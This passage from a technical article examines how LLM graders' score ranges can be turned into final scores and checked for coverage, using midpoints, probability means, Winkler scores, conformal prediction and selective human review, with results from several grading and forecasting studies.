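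With several graders, protection against the worst case can require pulling the midpoints toward the centre of the scale. Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, study experts who each give a range with the same stated confidence. The aim is one prediction whose squared error is never much larger than that of someone who knows everything the experts know. They assume that an extra expert's information adds no more when many others have already contributed than when few have. The best rule on a scale of 0 to 10 is

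final score = 5 + k × (average midpoint − 5)

where k lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the number of experts and the stated confidence. For three experts, the best confidence level is about 30%, and k is then about 0.61, so an average midpoint of 8 becomes 6.8. At confidence levels of 58% or more, k is 0, which means that the rule ignores the ranges and always answers 5.

This surprising result comes from outcomes like the fourth item's. A grader who must give an 80% range gives [0,10] whenever it estimates the chance of full credit at between 10% and 90%, so the range doesn't show which outcome it thinks is more likely. At a confidence of 30%, it gives [0,10] only for chances between 35% and 65%, and otherwise [0,0] or [10,10]. These narrower ranges don't distinguish a 70% chance from a 99% chance, since both produce [10,10]. The best confidence level balances these two losses of information.

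Song and colleagues have not tested the rule on real data, and it guards against contrived cases in which the experts' information is nearly useless until someone combines it. Shrinking every LLM grader's midpoints because of the rule would therefore be a mistake. The rule does suggest asking for a probability instead of a range on items that award full points or none.

### A best guess beside the range

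A developer can keep the range and ask for a third number, the best guess. Song and colleagues reproduce a question of this kind from a 2018 survey of chief financial officers. The officers were to give a "worst case" and a "best case" for economic growth, each with a one-in-ten chance of a result beyond it, and a best guess. The program can use the guess as the score, or average it with the two bounds, which gives the mean if the uncertainty has the triangular shape described above. For the fourth item, averaging in a guess of 10 would raise the score from 5 to 6.7, closer to the expected 8.

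However, "best guess" can mean different things. If an answer has an 80% chance of earning 10 points and a 20% chance of earning none, the most likely score and the median are both 10, but the mean is 8. *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2006) shows that experts resolve this in different ways. It examines 3,173 forecasts of US growth and inflation from 116 forecasters, who gave both a single prediction and the probabilities of ten intervals. Most single predictions were consistent with the mean, median or mode of the forecaster's own probabilities, but many were not. Those that were inconsistent tended to be too favourable, with higher growth or lower inflation than the probabilities implied, and forecasters who made them tended to do so again in the next survey.

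A best guess could therefore bring back the personal habits that ranges are meant to remove. The prompt can reduce this problem by defining the guess, for example as the average score many careful markers would give. The answer may still be off. Song and colleagues cite experiments in which people shown lopsided samples estimated the median fairly well but placed the mean too close to it.

### The mean of the model's own probabilities

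If the developer can read the probabilities of the score tokens, a program can calculate the mean directly by multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding the results. The mean preserves small differences that the single most likely score loses. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that very different distributions can share the same most likely score. A grader that assigns 95% probability to a 4 and one that splits its probability between 4 and 5 may both output 4, but their means differ.

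In the main test, by Wang and colleagues, graders scored pairs of answers. A grader was right if it gave the higher score to the answer people preferred, and half right if the scores tied. The comparison covered four models, with and without a written explanation, and three ways of judging a pair. The mean beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. The table shows the results, in per cent, for graders that scored each answer separately from 1 to 9 on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs.

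| Model | With explanation: most likely score / mean | Without explanation: most likely score / mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 / 87.4 | 84.0 / 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 / 72.7 | 72.2 / 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 / 63.8 | 62.7 / 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 / 64.6 | 66.0 / 75.2 |

The mean helps less after an explanation because the explanation concentrates the probability on fewer scores.

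Most of the gain comes from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored without an explanation, its most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the mean picked the preferred answer in 72% of those ties. A tie counts as half right, so breaking ties accounts for 0.17 × (72 − 50), or 3.7, of the 4 points gained. Rounding the mean to a whole number lost most of the benefit, lowering accuracy from 88.0% to 85.2%. A program that uses midpoints should likewise keep the half points.

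A finer scale does not help if the grader keeps choosing the same few numbers. When Wang and colleagues replaced the scale of 1 to 9 with one of 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of the pairs, and their accuracy fell to 81.7%. The mean reached 86.7% accuracy.

The mean has a similar advantage in newer models. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models, including Qwen3.5 9B, on five scales. In most runs, ranking answers by the mean score matched human rankings more closely than ranking them by the most likely score. No scale was consistently best.

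These studies compare the mean with the most likely score, so they support midpoints only indirectly. Like the mean, a midpoint can break ties. If two answers deserve 7 on balance, but one could be as low as 6 and the other as high as 8, their ranges are [6,7] and [7,8], with midpoints of 6.5 and 7.5. Unlike the mean, however, a midpoint doesn't reflect whether scores near one end of the range are more likely. The studies also test only how a grader orders answers, so they would not detect a consistent bias in its scores.

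### Reporting both ends

The last option is to calculate the result at both ends and see whether the conclusion changes. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, did something similar with human scores. Three students of Korean language and literature scored 30 essays, six by school students and 24 by LLMs, on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The rubric described only certain scores for each criterion, such as 1, 3 and 5. Of the 1,440 scores the readers gave, 47 fell between the described ones, and the rubric did not say what they meant. Park and Han kept those scores in the main analysis, then recalculated the averages twice, once with each of them moved down to the next described score and once with each moved up.

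| Writer | Scores as given | All 47 moved down | All 47 moved up |
|---|---|---|---|
| School students | 53.44 | 52.78 | 54.39 |
| GPT-4o | 74.11 | 73.00 | 74.89 |
| Solar | 67.67 | 66.33 | 69.22 |
| Qwen2 | 75.94 | 74.61 | 77.06 |
| Llama 3.1 | 69.44 | 68.83 | 70.44 |

No average moved by more than 1.56 points, and the order stayed the same both times. The midpoints of the last two columns are within 0.2 points of the original averages, so it hardly mattered here how the doubtful scores were treated, partly because they made up only 3% of all scores. An LLM grader that returns ranges may mark every item as doubtful, and the two ends can then be much further apart, as with 19 and 35 in the running example.

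Moving all the scores in the same direction is also a weak test, because the right reading might be the higher score for one writer and the lower for another. Even then, the students would come last, since their highest average, 54.39, is far below the lowest for any model, 66.33. But GPT-4o's highest average is above Qwen2's lowest, and Solar's highest is above Llama's lowest, so neither ordering is certain. A table of midpoints alone would show Qwen2 almost two points ahead of GPT-4o without showing that the order could be reversed.

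## Whether ranges contain the right score, and what their width is good for

Reporting both ends of a total helps only if the right total lies between them. A grader's midpoints can be accurate even when its ranges are far too narrow, so a developer who wants to use the ranges as well as the midpoints has to check how often the ranges contain the right score. Most of the evidence on this comes from estimates and forecasts, where researchers can compare each range with a definite answer.

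### How often stated ranges contain the answer

Epstein and colleagues used questions from the Science Olympiad, a student competition. Each question calls for a rough estimate, such as the number of pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10 trillion). The models answered in powers of ten, so a range of 12 to 14 means between 1 trillion and 100 trillion. The researchers tested the models' ranges at several confidence levels on 500 questions. The commercial models were small and inexpensive, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

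Ranges with a stated confidence of 99% contained the right answer only about 65% of the time on average. Asking for higher confidence made little difference. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the stated confidence was 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

Epstein and colleagues explain this with a "perception tunnel". They assume that a model has, in effect, a full distribution of plausible answers, but on each request uses only one section of it as if it were the whole. If that section holds 65% of the probability, a 90% range contains the answer 59% of the time (0.90 × 65%), and a 99% range 64% of the time. Coverage cannot exceed 65%, whatever the requested confidence level. This roughly matches GPT-4o mini's results, but other explanations might too.

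If the explanation is right, the section shifts from one request to the next, so a developer could get a better range by asking for a 90% range many times, then taking the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds. Epstein and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this approaches the correct range as the number of requests grows. The explanation is also a reason to trust midpoints less, because both bounds come from the same section and so rise and fall together.

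### Newer models and grading tasks

Newer models do better, but their ranges are still too narrow. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) gave 11 models 1,000 questions about figures that news articles reported between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the shortfall in silver supply. The models could search older articles before giving a 90% range. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the reported figure most often, at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4's at 76.4% and GPT-5.4's at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2's did so least often, at 61.5%. Three models also gave ranges at 80%, 90% and 95%. They widened their ranges as the level rose, but by too little, so their coverage fell further below the stated level.

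Coverage also depends on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt named no confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage was 68.2% instead of 75.3%, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 67.0% instead of 73.6%. The prompt in the running example asks for "defensible" scores and names no confidence level, so adding one might produce wider ranges.

*Argo-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on business data. Forecast ranges that were meant to contain the result 80% of the time contained it only 46% of the time. All the forecasts come from one simulated world, so many of the misses may share a cause. The agents had little to gain from narrowing their ranges, since reporting them honestly earned the best expected grade on 96.7% of the forecasts.

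It is unclear whether progress in AI will solve the problem. Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors. But *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated probabilities of 15 models on 200 questions and found that newer models were not always better calibrated.

None of these experiments asked for score ranges, and grading differs from forecasting in ways that could raise or lower coverage. Coverage could be higher because the grader can see the answer and the scale is bounded. On an item worth 10 points, [5,9] includes 5 of the 11 possible scores. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, most models had coverage above 80% when the right number was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was over 100,000. But the reference score is usually an average of human opinions, so a grader can miss it even after reading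 the answer perfectly.

Experiments with yes-or-no grading suggest that models are overconfident when grading too. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven open models check students' science answers, and measured each model's confidence from its own statement or its token probabilities. Overall, 86% of the confidence values were above 0.8, although average accuracy was only 70% to 78%. The gap between confidence and accuracy probably varies with the item. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. So a grader's ranges might be too narrow on the hardest items and wider than necessary on the easiest.

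### Scoring a range for coverage and width

A test of coverage alone would reward a grader for returning [0,10] every time. The Winkler interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, also counts width against a range:

Winkler score = width + (2/α) × distance of the reference score outside the range

Here α is the share of ranges that may miss the reference score, so it is 0.1 for 90% ranges, and each point by which the reference score falls outside the range adds 20. Lower scores are better. If the reference score is 9, the range [6,8] scores 2 + 20 × 1 = 22, while [5,9] scores 4, because it is 4 points wide and contains the 9.

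Because of the multiplier, honest ranges minimize the expected penalty. Raising the upper bound slightly always adds the amount of the increase to the penalty, but subtracts 20 times that amount whenever the right score lies above the range. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of a higher score is more than 1 in 20. The same holds for lowering the lower bound, so the best range leaves a 5% chance that the right score is above it and a 5% chance that it is below.

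In the running example, the experts' scores were 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the ranges were [6,8], [4,7], [9,10] and [0,10]. Their Winkler scores are 2, 23, 1 and 10, an average of 9. A range of [0,10] for every item would have averaged 10, so missing one score by one point almost cancels the advantage of the narrower ranges. If the second range had been [4,8], the average would have been 4.25.

Ranges can have better coverage but a worse Winkler score. Epstein and colleagues also derived ranges from GPT-4o mini's token probabilities. At the 90% level, this raised coverage from 63% to 85%, but the Winkler score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fairly wide ranges that still missed 32% of the answers.

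A better Winkler score doesn't always mean a better final score either. The ranges [6,8] and [5,9] have the same midpoint, 7, so both would make the total 2 points too low when the reference score is 9.

### Fitting ranges to 19 graded examples

Conformal prediction can correct the coverage of a grader's ranges, whatever causes their errors. Suppose experts and an LLM have both graded 19 answers on one item, and the developer wants ranges that contain the experts' score 90% of the time.

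For each answer, a program measures how far the reference score lies outside the LLM's range. If the range is [6,8], a reference score of 9 has a distance of 1 and 8 has a distance of 0. A score inside the range has a negative distance, measured to the nearer bound, so 7 has a distance of −1. The program then sorts the 19 distances, which might look like this.

| Distance outside the range | Number of answers | Running count |
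|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 3 |
| −1 | 5 | 8 |
| 0 | 5 | 13 |
| 1 | 3 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 |
| 4 | 1 | 19 |

The 18th smallest distance is 2, so the program moves both bounds of every new range outward by 2 points, turning [6,8] into [4,10]. The original ranges contained 13 of the 19 reference scores, or 68%. Moving their bounds outward by 2 points raises the count to 18. If the 18th distance were negative, the same rule would make the ranges narrower.

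The program uses the 18th distance because a new answer brings the number of distances to 20. If the new answer resembles the graded ones, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest of the graded distances. For n examples, the rank is

(1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

A program that used the 17th distance would guarantee only 85%. *A level is not a rank* (2026) audits how ten software libraries convert a confidence level into a rank. The conversion can also fail with too few examples. At 99% confidence, the formula gives a rank of 20, but there are only 19 distances, so the only safe range is the whole scale. A developer who wants 99% confidence needs at least 99 graded examples.

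The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 19 examples the developer might have drawn. For any one set, the true coverage is typically between about 83% and 97%. With 199 examples, it is typically between 88% and 92%.

In FermiEval, this adjustment brought the coverage of all the commercial models close to the stated level. GPT-4o mini's Winkler score for 99% ranges fell from 238 to 109.

The method can also use a model's probabilities instead of a range, as *Beyond the Score* (2025) describes for essays. A program calculates how poorly each possible score fits the model's probabilities and keeps the scores whose misfit is below a threshold, which it sets using graded essays. Unlike a range, the set can have gaps, so for the all-or-nothing item in the running example it could contain just 0 and 10.

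### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee requires new answers to resemble the graded examples closely enough that shuffling the two together would not change their statistical properties, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. Examples drawn at random from the same pile of exam papers as the new answers meet this condition. Examples from last year's exam may not, and even this year's may stop meeting it if the developer switches to another model or students learn what the grader rewards.

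Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the overall share of ranges that contain the right score. If about four fifths of the answers are easy, ranges could contain the right score for 98% of the easy answers and only 60% of the hard ones, and still reach 90% overall. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction with models that grade answers about images. When the ranges were fitted separately for easy, medium and hard tasks, they were narrower on the easy tasks and contained the right score more often on the hard ones.

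Good coverage can also require ranges too wide to be useful. For one model, ranges had to average 3.05 points wide to reach 90% coverage on a scale from 1 to 5, where the maximum width is 4. The same model and method gave ranges 4.5 times narrower on picture captions that several people had scored. Width therefore depends on the task and the quality of the human scores as well as on the grader.

Widening a range equally on both sides changes its midpoint only when a bound would go past the end of the scale, and this can make the final score worse. In the running example, moving every bound outward by 2 points gives [4,10], [2,9], [7,10] and [0,10]. All four ranges now contain the experts' scores, compared with three before. But the third range can't extend above 10, so its midpoint falls from 9.5 to 8.5 and the final score falls from 27 to 26, slightly further from the experts' total of 34.

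### Ten ranges and one total

If ten ranges each have a 90% chance of containing the right score and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If each has only a 65% chance, it is about 1%. A long rubric will therefore almost always include some ranges that miss the right score. For a 90% chance that all ten contain it, each would need about a 99% chance.

The total range can still contain the right total when one item's range misses, because the other items' ranges can be wide enough to make up for the miss. In the running example, the range [4,7] missed the experts' score of 8, but the total range of 19 to 35 contained their total of 34. The table shows how often the summed range of ten items contains the right total, assuming the errors are equally large on every item, follow a bell curve and are centred on the midpoints.

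| Correlation between item errors | Item ranges with 90% coverage | Item ranges with 65% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 99.3% | 88% |
| 1 | 90% | 65% |

Summing the bounds can thus hide a good deal of overconfidence in the item ranges. The root-sum-of-squares rule gives a narrower total range that does not hide it. If the errors are independent, this range contains the right total as often as the item ranges contain the right scores, 90% or 65% of the time.

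Steady bias makes the summed range less likely to contain the right total. Suppose the item ranges are as wide as those in the right-hand column and the errors are independent, but the grader also scores every item too high by one standard deviation of its random error. The summed range would then contain the right total only 42% of the time.

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) sums ranges in a similar way, but takes the bounds from human scores. Two people score every aspect of an essay, and a program adds up the lower scores and the higher scores separately. The study counts how many of the model's totals fall between the two sums. This test is lenient because the range can extend beyond both people's totals. Suppose one person gives 6 and 8 on two aspects and the other gives 8 and 6. Both totals are 14, but the range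 runs from 12 to 16, so a model total of 12 would count as plausible.

### Whether doubt predicts error

Ranges that are too narrow overall can still be useful if the wider ones have larger errors. Qin and Andriushchenko checked this by comparing the width of each range with the distance from its midpoint to the right answer. All 11 models tended to give wider ranges when their midpoints were further off, but the strength of this relationship varied considerably between models.

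In grading, the spread of repeated scores can serve the same purpose. Li, Filippov and colleagues compared 14 ways of measuring doubt from five runs, some based on the scores and others on the wording of the explanations. The score-based measures worked better. The best was entropy, which rises as the scores spread more evenly over more values. Counting the different scores worked less well.

This suggests keeping all the scores, since a range records only the lowest and highest. Five runs that give 6, 6, 6, 6 and 8 have the same range, [6,8], as five that give 6, 8, 7, 8 and 6, but the grader is much less consistent in the second set. The ranking of the measures varied more between exam questions than between models, so a developer should test a measure on the rubric in use.

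Checking whether runs agree doesn't reveal errors that the model repeats. In the experiment by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, 89.5% of the five-run votes were unanimous, but roughly a quarter of the verdicts were wrong. Even if every split vote had led to a wrong verdict, more than half of the errors would have come from unanimous votes.

Asking the models for their confidence worked better than measuring agreement between runs, and it needed one run instead of five. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.166 for stated confidence, 0.229 for agreement between runs and 0.235 for token probabilities. This doesn't contradict Li, Filippov and colleagues, who compared only measures based on repeated runs. The results are also mildly encouraging for stated ranges, although the models were rating their confidence in yes-or-no verdicts, not giving ranges.

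The signal was weak, however. For the larger models, a correct verdict had higher stated confidence than a wrong one in only 61% to 64% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Token probabilities did slightly better on two of the three sets of answers, at 64% and 66%. So they were sometimes better for deciding which verdicts to check first, though they were worse estimates of accuracy.

### Sending doubtful answers to people

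If uncertainty predicts error, a program can accept the grades with low uncertainty and send the rest to a person. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* on SciEntsBank, a collection of short science answers. Qwen 2.5 72B graded each answer ten times, and the program accepted a grade only if enough runs agreed. The researchers raised the required agreement from 55% to 95%.

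| Labels | Share graded by the LLM | Accuracy on that share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 98.2% → 85.6% | 77.4% → 81.1% |
| Five categories | 92.8% → 54% | 59.3% → 64.1% |

The stricter rule raised accuracy, but with five categories it withdrew about 39% of all answers. The figures imply that the LLM had graded about 53% of the withdrawn answers correctly, compared with 64% of those the rule kept. More than half of the additional human work would therefore have gone to answers that already had the right label, and over a third of the accepted labels were still wrong.

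Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues asked what share of verdicts a school could accept without human checking if at most 5% of the accepted verdicts may be wrong. The highest share was 19.5%, for Llama 3.3 70B on SciEntsBank, so a person would have to check the other four fifths.

A University of Amsterdam study, *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2026), had better results. It used 130 questions from a programming course with 46 students. Three small models graded each answer 20 times, and the most frequent score became the grade. When too few runs agreed on that score, the program replaced it with a human grader's score. The researchers report that this improved accuracy and cut manual grading time by 40% to 90%.

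Korthals and colleagues used the first assignment to choose a threshold of 70% agreement, then tested it on the other four. Only the three models together matched human accuracy on all four, and they typically saved between 26% and 58% of the grading time. Single models sometimes saved more than 80%, partly because they repeatedly gave the same wrong scores, which the program then accepted.

Human review mattered most for individual students. Without it, the combined models put one student's grade 3.2 points outside the range of the human grades, on the Dutch ten-point scale. After review, no grade was more than 0.4 points outside that range. The experiment probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the replacement scores came from the same four people whose most common score counted as correct.

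Disagreement between scores may be a less useful warning of mistakes with larger models. GPT-5 was more accurate than the small models, but its repeated scores were so consistent that flagging disagreements improved its results only slightly. Combining it with two weaker models exposed more of its confident mistakes but required more human grading. Korthals and colleagues suggest that models like GPT-5 might make human review unnecessary, though the few confident mistakes that remain would be the hardest to find.

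A developer using ranges faces the same problem, because a width limit flags [0,10] but not a [2,3] that should have been [7,8]. Having a person regrade a random sample of answers with narrow ranges would show how common such errors are.

Some human time may be better spent revising the rubric. One criterion in the Amsterdam course deducted a point from students who did not "explicitly" mention division by zero, and GPT-4o graded 45% of the answers incorrectly. The researchers changed the criterion to accept any explanation that one cannot divide by zero, and the error rate fell to 14%. Other models did the later grading, so the new wording may not explain the whole improvement.

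### Overlapping ranges

If two students' total ranges overlap, it is tempting to conclude that the grader can't tell them apart. This is often wrong. Suppose one student has a 90% range of 22 to 32 points and another has a range of 30 to 40, with midpoints of 27 and 35. The ranges overlap by 2 points. But if the errors are independent, the uncertainty of the difference follows the root-sum-of-squares rule:

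8 ± √(5² + 5²) = 8 ± 7.1

The range for the difference is about 0.9 to 15.1, which excludes zero. If the errors follow a bell curve and there is no other information about the students, the second student has about a 97% chance of deserving the higher score. The chance may be higher if one LLM graded both answers, because any leniency that affects them equally cancels in the difference.

This calculation needs ranges with known coverage. If the "90%" ranges contain the right total only 65% of the time, the chance falls to about 85%. When two ranges are certain to contain the right totals, a gap between them shows which total is higher, while an overlap means that either order is possible. If nobody has tested the ranges, a gap is only weak evidence of the order.

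### A pass mark inside the range

When the pass mark lies inside a student's total range, the grader has not settled whether the student passes. Suppose the pass mark is 26 in the running example, where the range is 19 to 35. The total is at most 25 if the final figure in the fourth item is wrong and at least 29 if it is right, so a person needs to check only that item. The midpoint of 27 is misleading here because it suggests that the student passes by one point.

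A range's closeness to the pass mark is often a better reason to review a score than its width. If the pass mark lies between 25 and 27, a student with a range of 28 to 38 passes whatever the exact total is, while one with a range of 25 to 27 needs another look, though that range is much narrower. This works only if the ranges reliably contain the right score. If they haven't been tested, it is safer to also review totals near the pass mark whose ranges don't include it.

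A range that includes the pass mark doesn't justify passing the student automatically. Suppose a school passes everyone whose upper total reaches 26. A student with a range of 16 to 30 would pass, while one with a range of 24 to 25 would fail despite having the higher midpoint. This would reward answers that are hard to grade, and students could learn to write vaguely. Failing everyone whose lower total is below 26 would penalise students for uncertainty in the grading that may come from a badly written criterion.

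## Experiments that score by the midpoint of an interval

Few researchers have checked how close midpoints come to human ratings. Sheng and colleagues did this for ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, using ranges fitted to human ratings. In one case, the average squared error fell from 3.907 for the grader's own scores to 0.442 for the midpoints, but most of that drop probably came from the fitting rather than from the use of midpoints.

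### Ranges learned from human ratings

The graders were GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B ("DeepSeek" below). They rated 1,600 summaries of news articles and 1,400 summaries of dialogues for consistency with the source, coherence, fluency and relevance. Three people had rated every summary on the same four qualities, and the average of their ratings was the reference score. The models also gave overall ratings to about 200 answers from each of four sets of reasoning questions, which cover everyday situations (CosmosQA), facts and numbers in a passage (DROP), whether one statement follows from another (e-SNLI) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

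Sheng and colleagues compared nine ways of fitting ranges and used one of them, R2CCP, for the midpoints. R2CCP divides the scale into small sections. A neural network trained on human ratings uses the probabilities that the grader assigns to the tokens 1 to 5 to estimate how likely the reference score is to fall in each section. A conformal step then sets a probability threshold, and the range for a new answer consists of every part of the scale above that threshold. If these parts are separate, the program joins them, so 1 to 1.35 and 2.02 to 3.1 become [1, 3.1]. The midpoint of that range is 2.05, just above the gap to which the network assigned a low probability.

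The researchers used half of each dataset for fitting and the other half for testing, and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

### Coverage and rounding

The ranges were meant to contain the reference score 90% of the time. They came close on the news summaries but fell short on the reasoning answers. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini on both. The widest possible range is 4 points.

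| What the model rated | Average width | Coverage | Coverage after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: consistency | 0.69 | 90.9% | 92.2% |
| News: coherence | 2.62 | 89.6% | 92.8% |
| News: fluency | 0.92 | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| News: relevance | 1.97 | 89.7% | 93.4% |
| CosmosQA | 2.96 | 85.9% | 89.5% |
| DROP | 2.43 | 84.7% | 89.2% |
| e-SNLI | 1.75 | 84.0% | 90.1% |
| GSM8K | 2.15 | 85.1% | 86.9% |

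Sheng and colleagues suspect that the reasoning sets were too small. Small sets explain why coverage varied so much between splits, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points compared with 2 or 3 for the news summaries. But they should not lower average coverage, because the conformal rule already accounts for the number of examples. One possible cause of the low average is that some answers were used both to train the network and to set the threshold, since a network usually fits the answers it has learned from better than new ones.

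Rounding moves each bound to the nearest possible rating. The average of three whole-number ratings is always a multiple of one third, so [4.6, 4.9] becomes [4.67, 5]. Raising the lower bound to 4.67 excludes no possible rating, because none lies between 4.6 and 4.67. Raising the upper bound to 5 adds a rating that was just outside the range. Coverage can therefore rise but not fall, and the average width hardly changes because some bounds move inward and others outward. A program could round the ranges for rubric items in the same way, provided that the reference scores can take only the permitted values.

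Rounding can shift the midpoint of a single range. In an example by Sheng and colleagues, [2.2, 4.4] becomes [2, 4], so the recommended score falls from 3.3 to 3. Over a whole dataset, these shifts nearly cancelled out, and the squared error changed by less than 0.01 for every quality scored in the news summaries.

Some of the width reflects disagreement between people. For comparison, the researchers built ranges around the rating of one randomly chosen human rater. For the coherence of news summaries, these ranges were 2.0 points wide and contained the average human rating 95.6% of the time. GPT-4o mini's ranges in the same split were 2.65 points wide and contained it 89.9% of the time. The human rater had an advantage because their rating made up a third of the average.

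### What the midpoints achieved

Sheng and colleagues compared the midpoint with the grader's own score and with the mean of its score probabilities. The table gives all three for the news summaries, in that order, with the midpoints taken before rounding.

| Grader and quality | Squared error: score / mean / midpoint | Rank correlation: score / mean / midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, coherence | 1.729 / 1.643 / 0.791 | 0.446 / 0.514 / 0.512 |
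| GPT-4o mini, consistency | 1.674 / 1.548 / 0.510 | 0.480 / 0.478 / 0.455 |
| GPT-4o mini, fluency | 3.907 / 3.412 / 0.442 | 0.219 / 0.319 / 0.330 |
| GPT-4o mini, relevance | 1.009 / 0.865 / 0.418 | 0.512 / 0.567 / 0.546 |
| DeepSeek, coherence | 1.010 / 0.869 / 0.599 | 0.549 / 0.599 / 0.663 |
| DeepSeek, consistency | 1.229 / 1.439 / 0.564 | 0.467 / 0.468 / 0.445 |
| DeepSeek, fluency | 2.843 / 2.783 / 0.373 | 0.387 / 0.420 / 0.391 |
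| DeepSeek, relevance | 0.763 / 0.646 / 0.431 | 0.520 / 0.565 / 0.555 |
| Qwen, coherence | 1.432 / 1.282 / 0.675 | 0.426 / 0.539 / 0.603 |
| Qwen, consistency | 2.068 / 1.847 / 0.469 | 0.458 / 0.483 / 0.465 |
| Qwen, fluency | 4.476 / 4.236 / 0.414 | 0.310 / 0.363 / 0.340 |
| Qwen, relevance | 1.188 / 1.091 / 0.407 | 0.498 / 0.555 / 0.571 |

The midpoint had the smallest squared error in every row, often by a wide margin, but it ranked the summaries best in only 4 of the 12 rows. On fluency, GPT-4o mini's squared error fell by 89%, while its rank correlation rose only from 0.319 for the mean to 0.330 for the midpoint. On consistency, the midpoint ranked the summaries slightly worse than the grader's own scores did (0.455 against 0.480). Rounding the midpoints raised the correlation to 0.506, possibly because many summaries have the same human rating for consistency and rounding gives more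 of them the same midpoint.

Midpoints did better on the dialogue summaries. The squared error again fell in all 12 cases, and the midpoint ranked the summaries better than both alternatives in 8. The largest gains were on coherence, where Qwen's rank correlation rose from 0.358 for the mean to 0.583 for the midpoint.

On the reasoning answers, midpoints often made the scores less accurate. Across 24 comparisons (three graders, four sets of questions and two prompts), the midpoint had a larger squared error than both alternatives in 11 and a smaller one than both in 7, although Sheng and colleagues describe midpoints as consistently less biased. Midpoints tended to do best where the grader's own scores were poor. Qwen with a prompt to write its own answer first was the most accurate combination on all four sets, and its midpoint was worse than both alternatives every time. On the mathematics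 answers, using the midpoint raised this combination's average absolute error from 0.65 to 1.06 points. Mathematics answers are mostly right or wrong, so a range covering both possibilities may have put the midpoint on a score that few people gave, as with the fourth item of the running example.

### Whether the midpoint deserves the credit

Sheng and colleagues used hundreds of human ratings to produce the midpoints, whereas they took the scores and means directly from the grader. A fair comparison would also correct the grader's scores using the same human ratings, but neither the main results nor the appendices include one.

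For fluency, the mean of GPT-4o mini's probabilities was off by 1.733 points on average. If all these errors were in the same direction, a constant correction of 1.733 points would reduce the squared error from 3.412 to about 0.41 (3.412 − 1.733²), slightly less than the midpoint's 0.442. Some errors probably went the other way, so the corrected squared error would be higher than 0.41.

Giving every summary the same score might have done nearly as well. A correlation of 0.33 with the human ratings can account for at most 0.33², or 11%, of their variance, so a squared error of 0.442 implies a total variance of at most about 0.442 / 0.89, or 0.50. A program that always returned the average human rating would have a squared error equal to that variance. This calculation is approximate because it treats the rank correlation as an ordinary one. Most of the drop from 3.907 could therefore come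 from learning what score people usually give for fluency.

In *Quantitative LLM Judges*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) used a program to correct single scores instead. The grader, a small model, writes an explanation and a score. A linear regression then predicts the human score from that score and a numerical representation of the explanation. In one experiment, Prometheus rated summaries of online posts from 1 to 7, and the regression learned from 859 human ratings. The squared error fell from 6.346 to 2.626, but the rank correlation also fell, from 0.315 to 0.292. This matches the pattern on fluency, although this experiment used no ranges.

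The paper also reports how often each pair of human and Prometheus scores occurred, so one can calculate how other simple corrections would have done on the 6,312 test summaries.

| Score for each summary | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Prometheus's own score | 6.35 |
| The same score plus 1.57 points, the average shortfall | 3.90 |
| The average human score, 4.98, for every summary | 2.87 |
| Regression on the score and the explanation | 2.63 |
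| Best straight-line correction of the score alone | 2.58 |

Removing the steady bias accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. Most of the rest comes from pulling the scores closer together, since a grader that tracks human ratings only weakly should not spread its scores as widely as people do. The regression beat the constant score by only 8%. The calculation slightly favors the straight-line correction, because it fits that correction to the test summaries themselves, but it suggests that the explanations added little.

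The rubric probably contributed to the large initial error. It described only the scores 1, 4 and 7, and the grader had to interpolate between them. Prometheus gave one of those three scores to 99% of the summaries. With ranges, such a grader could answer [4,7] and the midpoint would be 5.5, which is one of the more plausible ways ranges could help.

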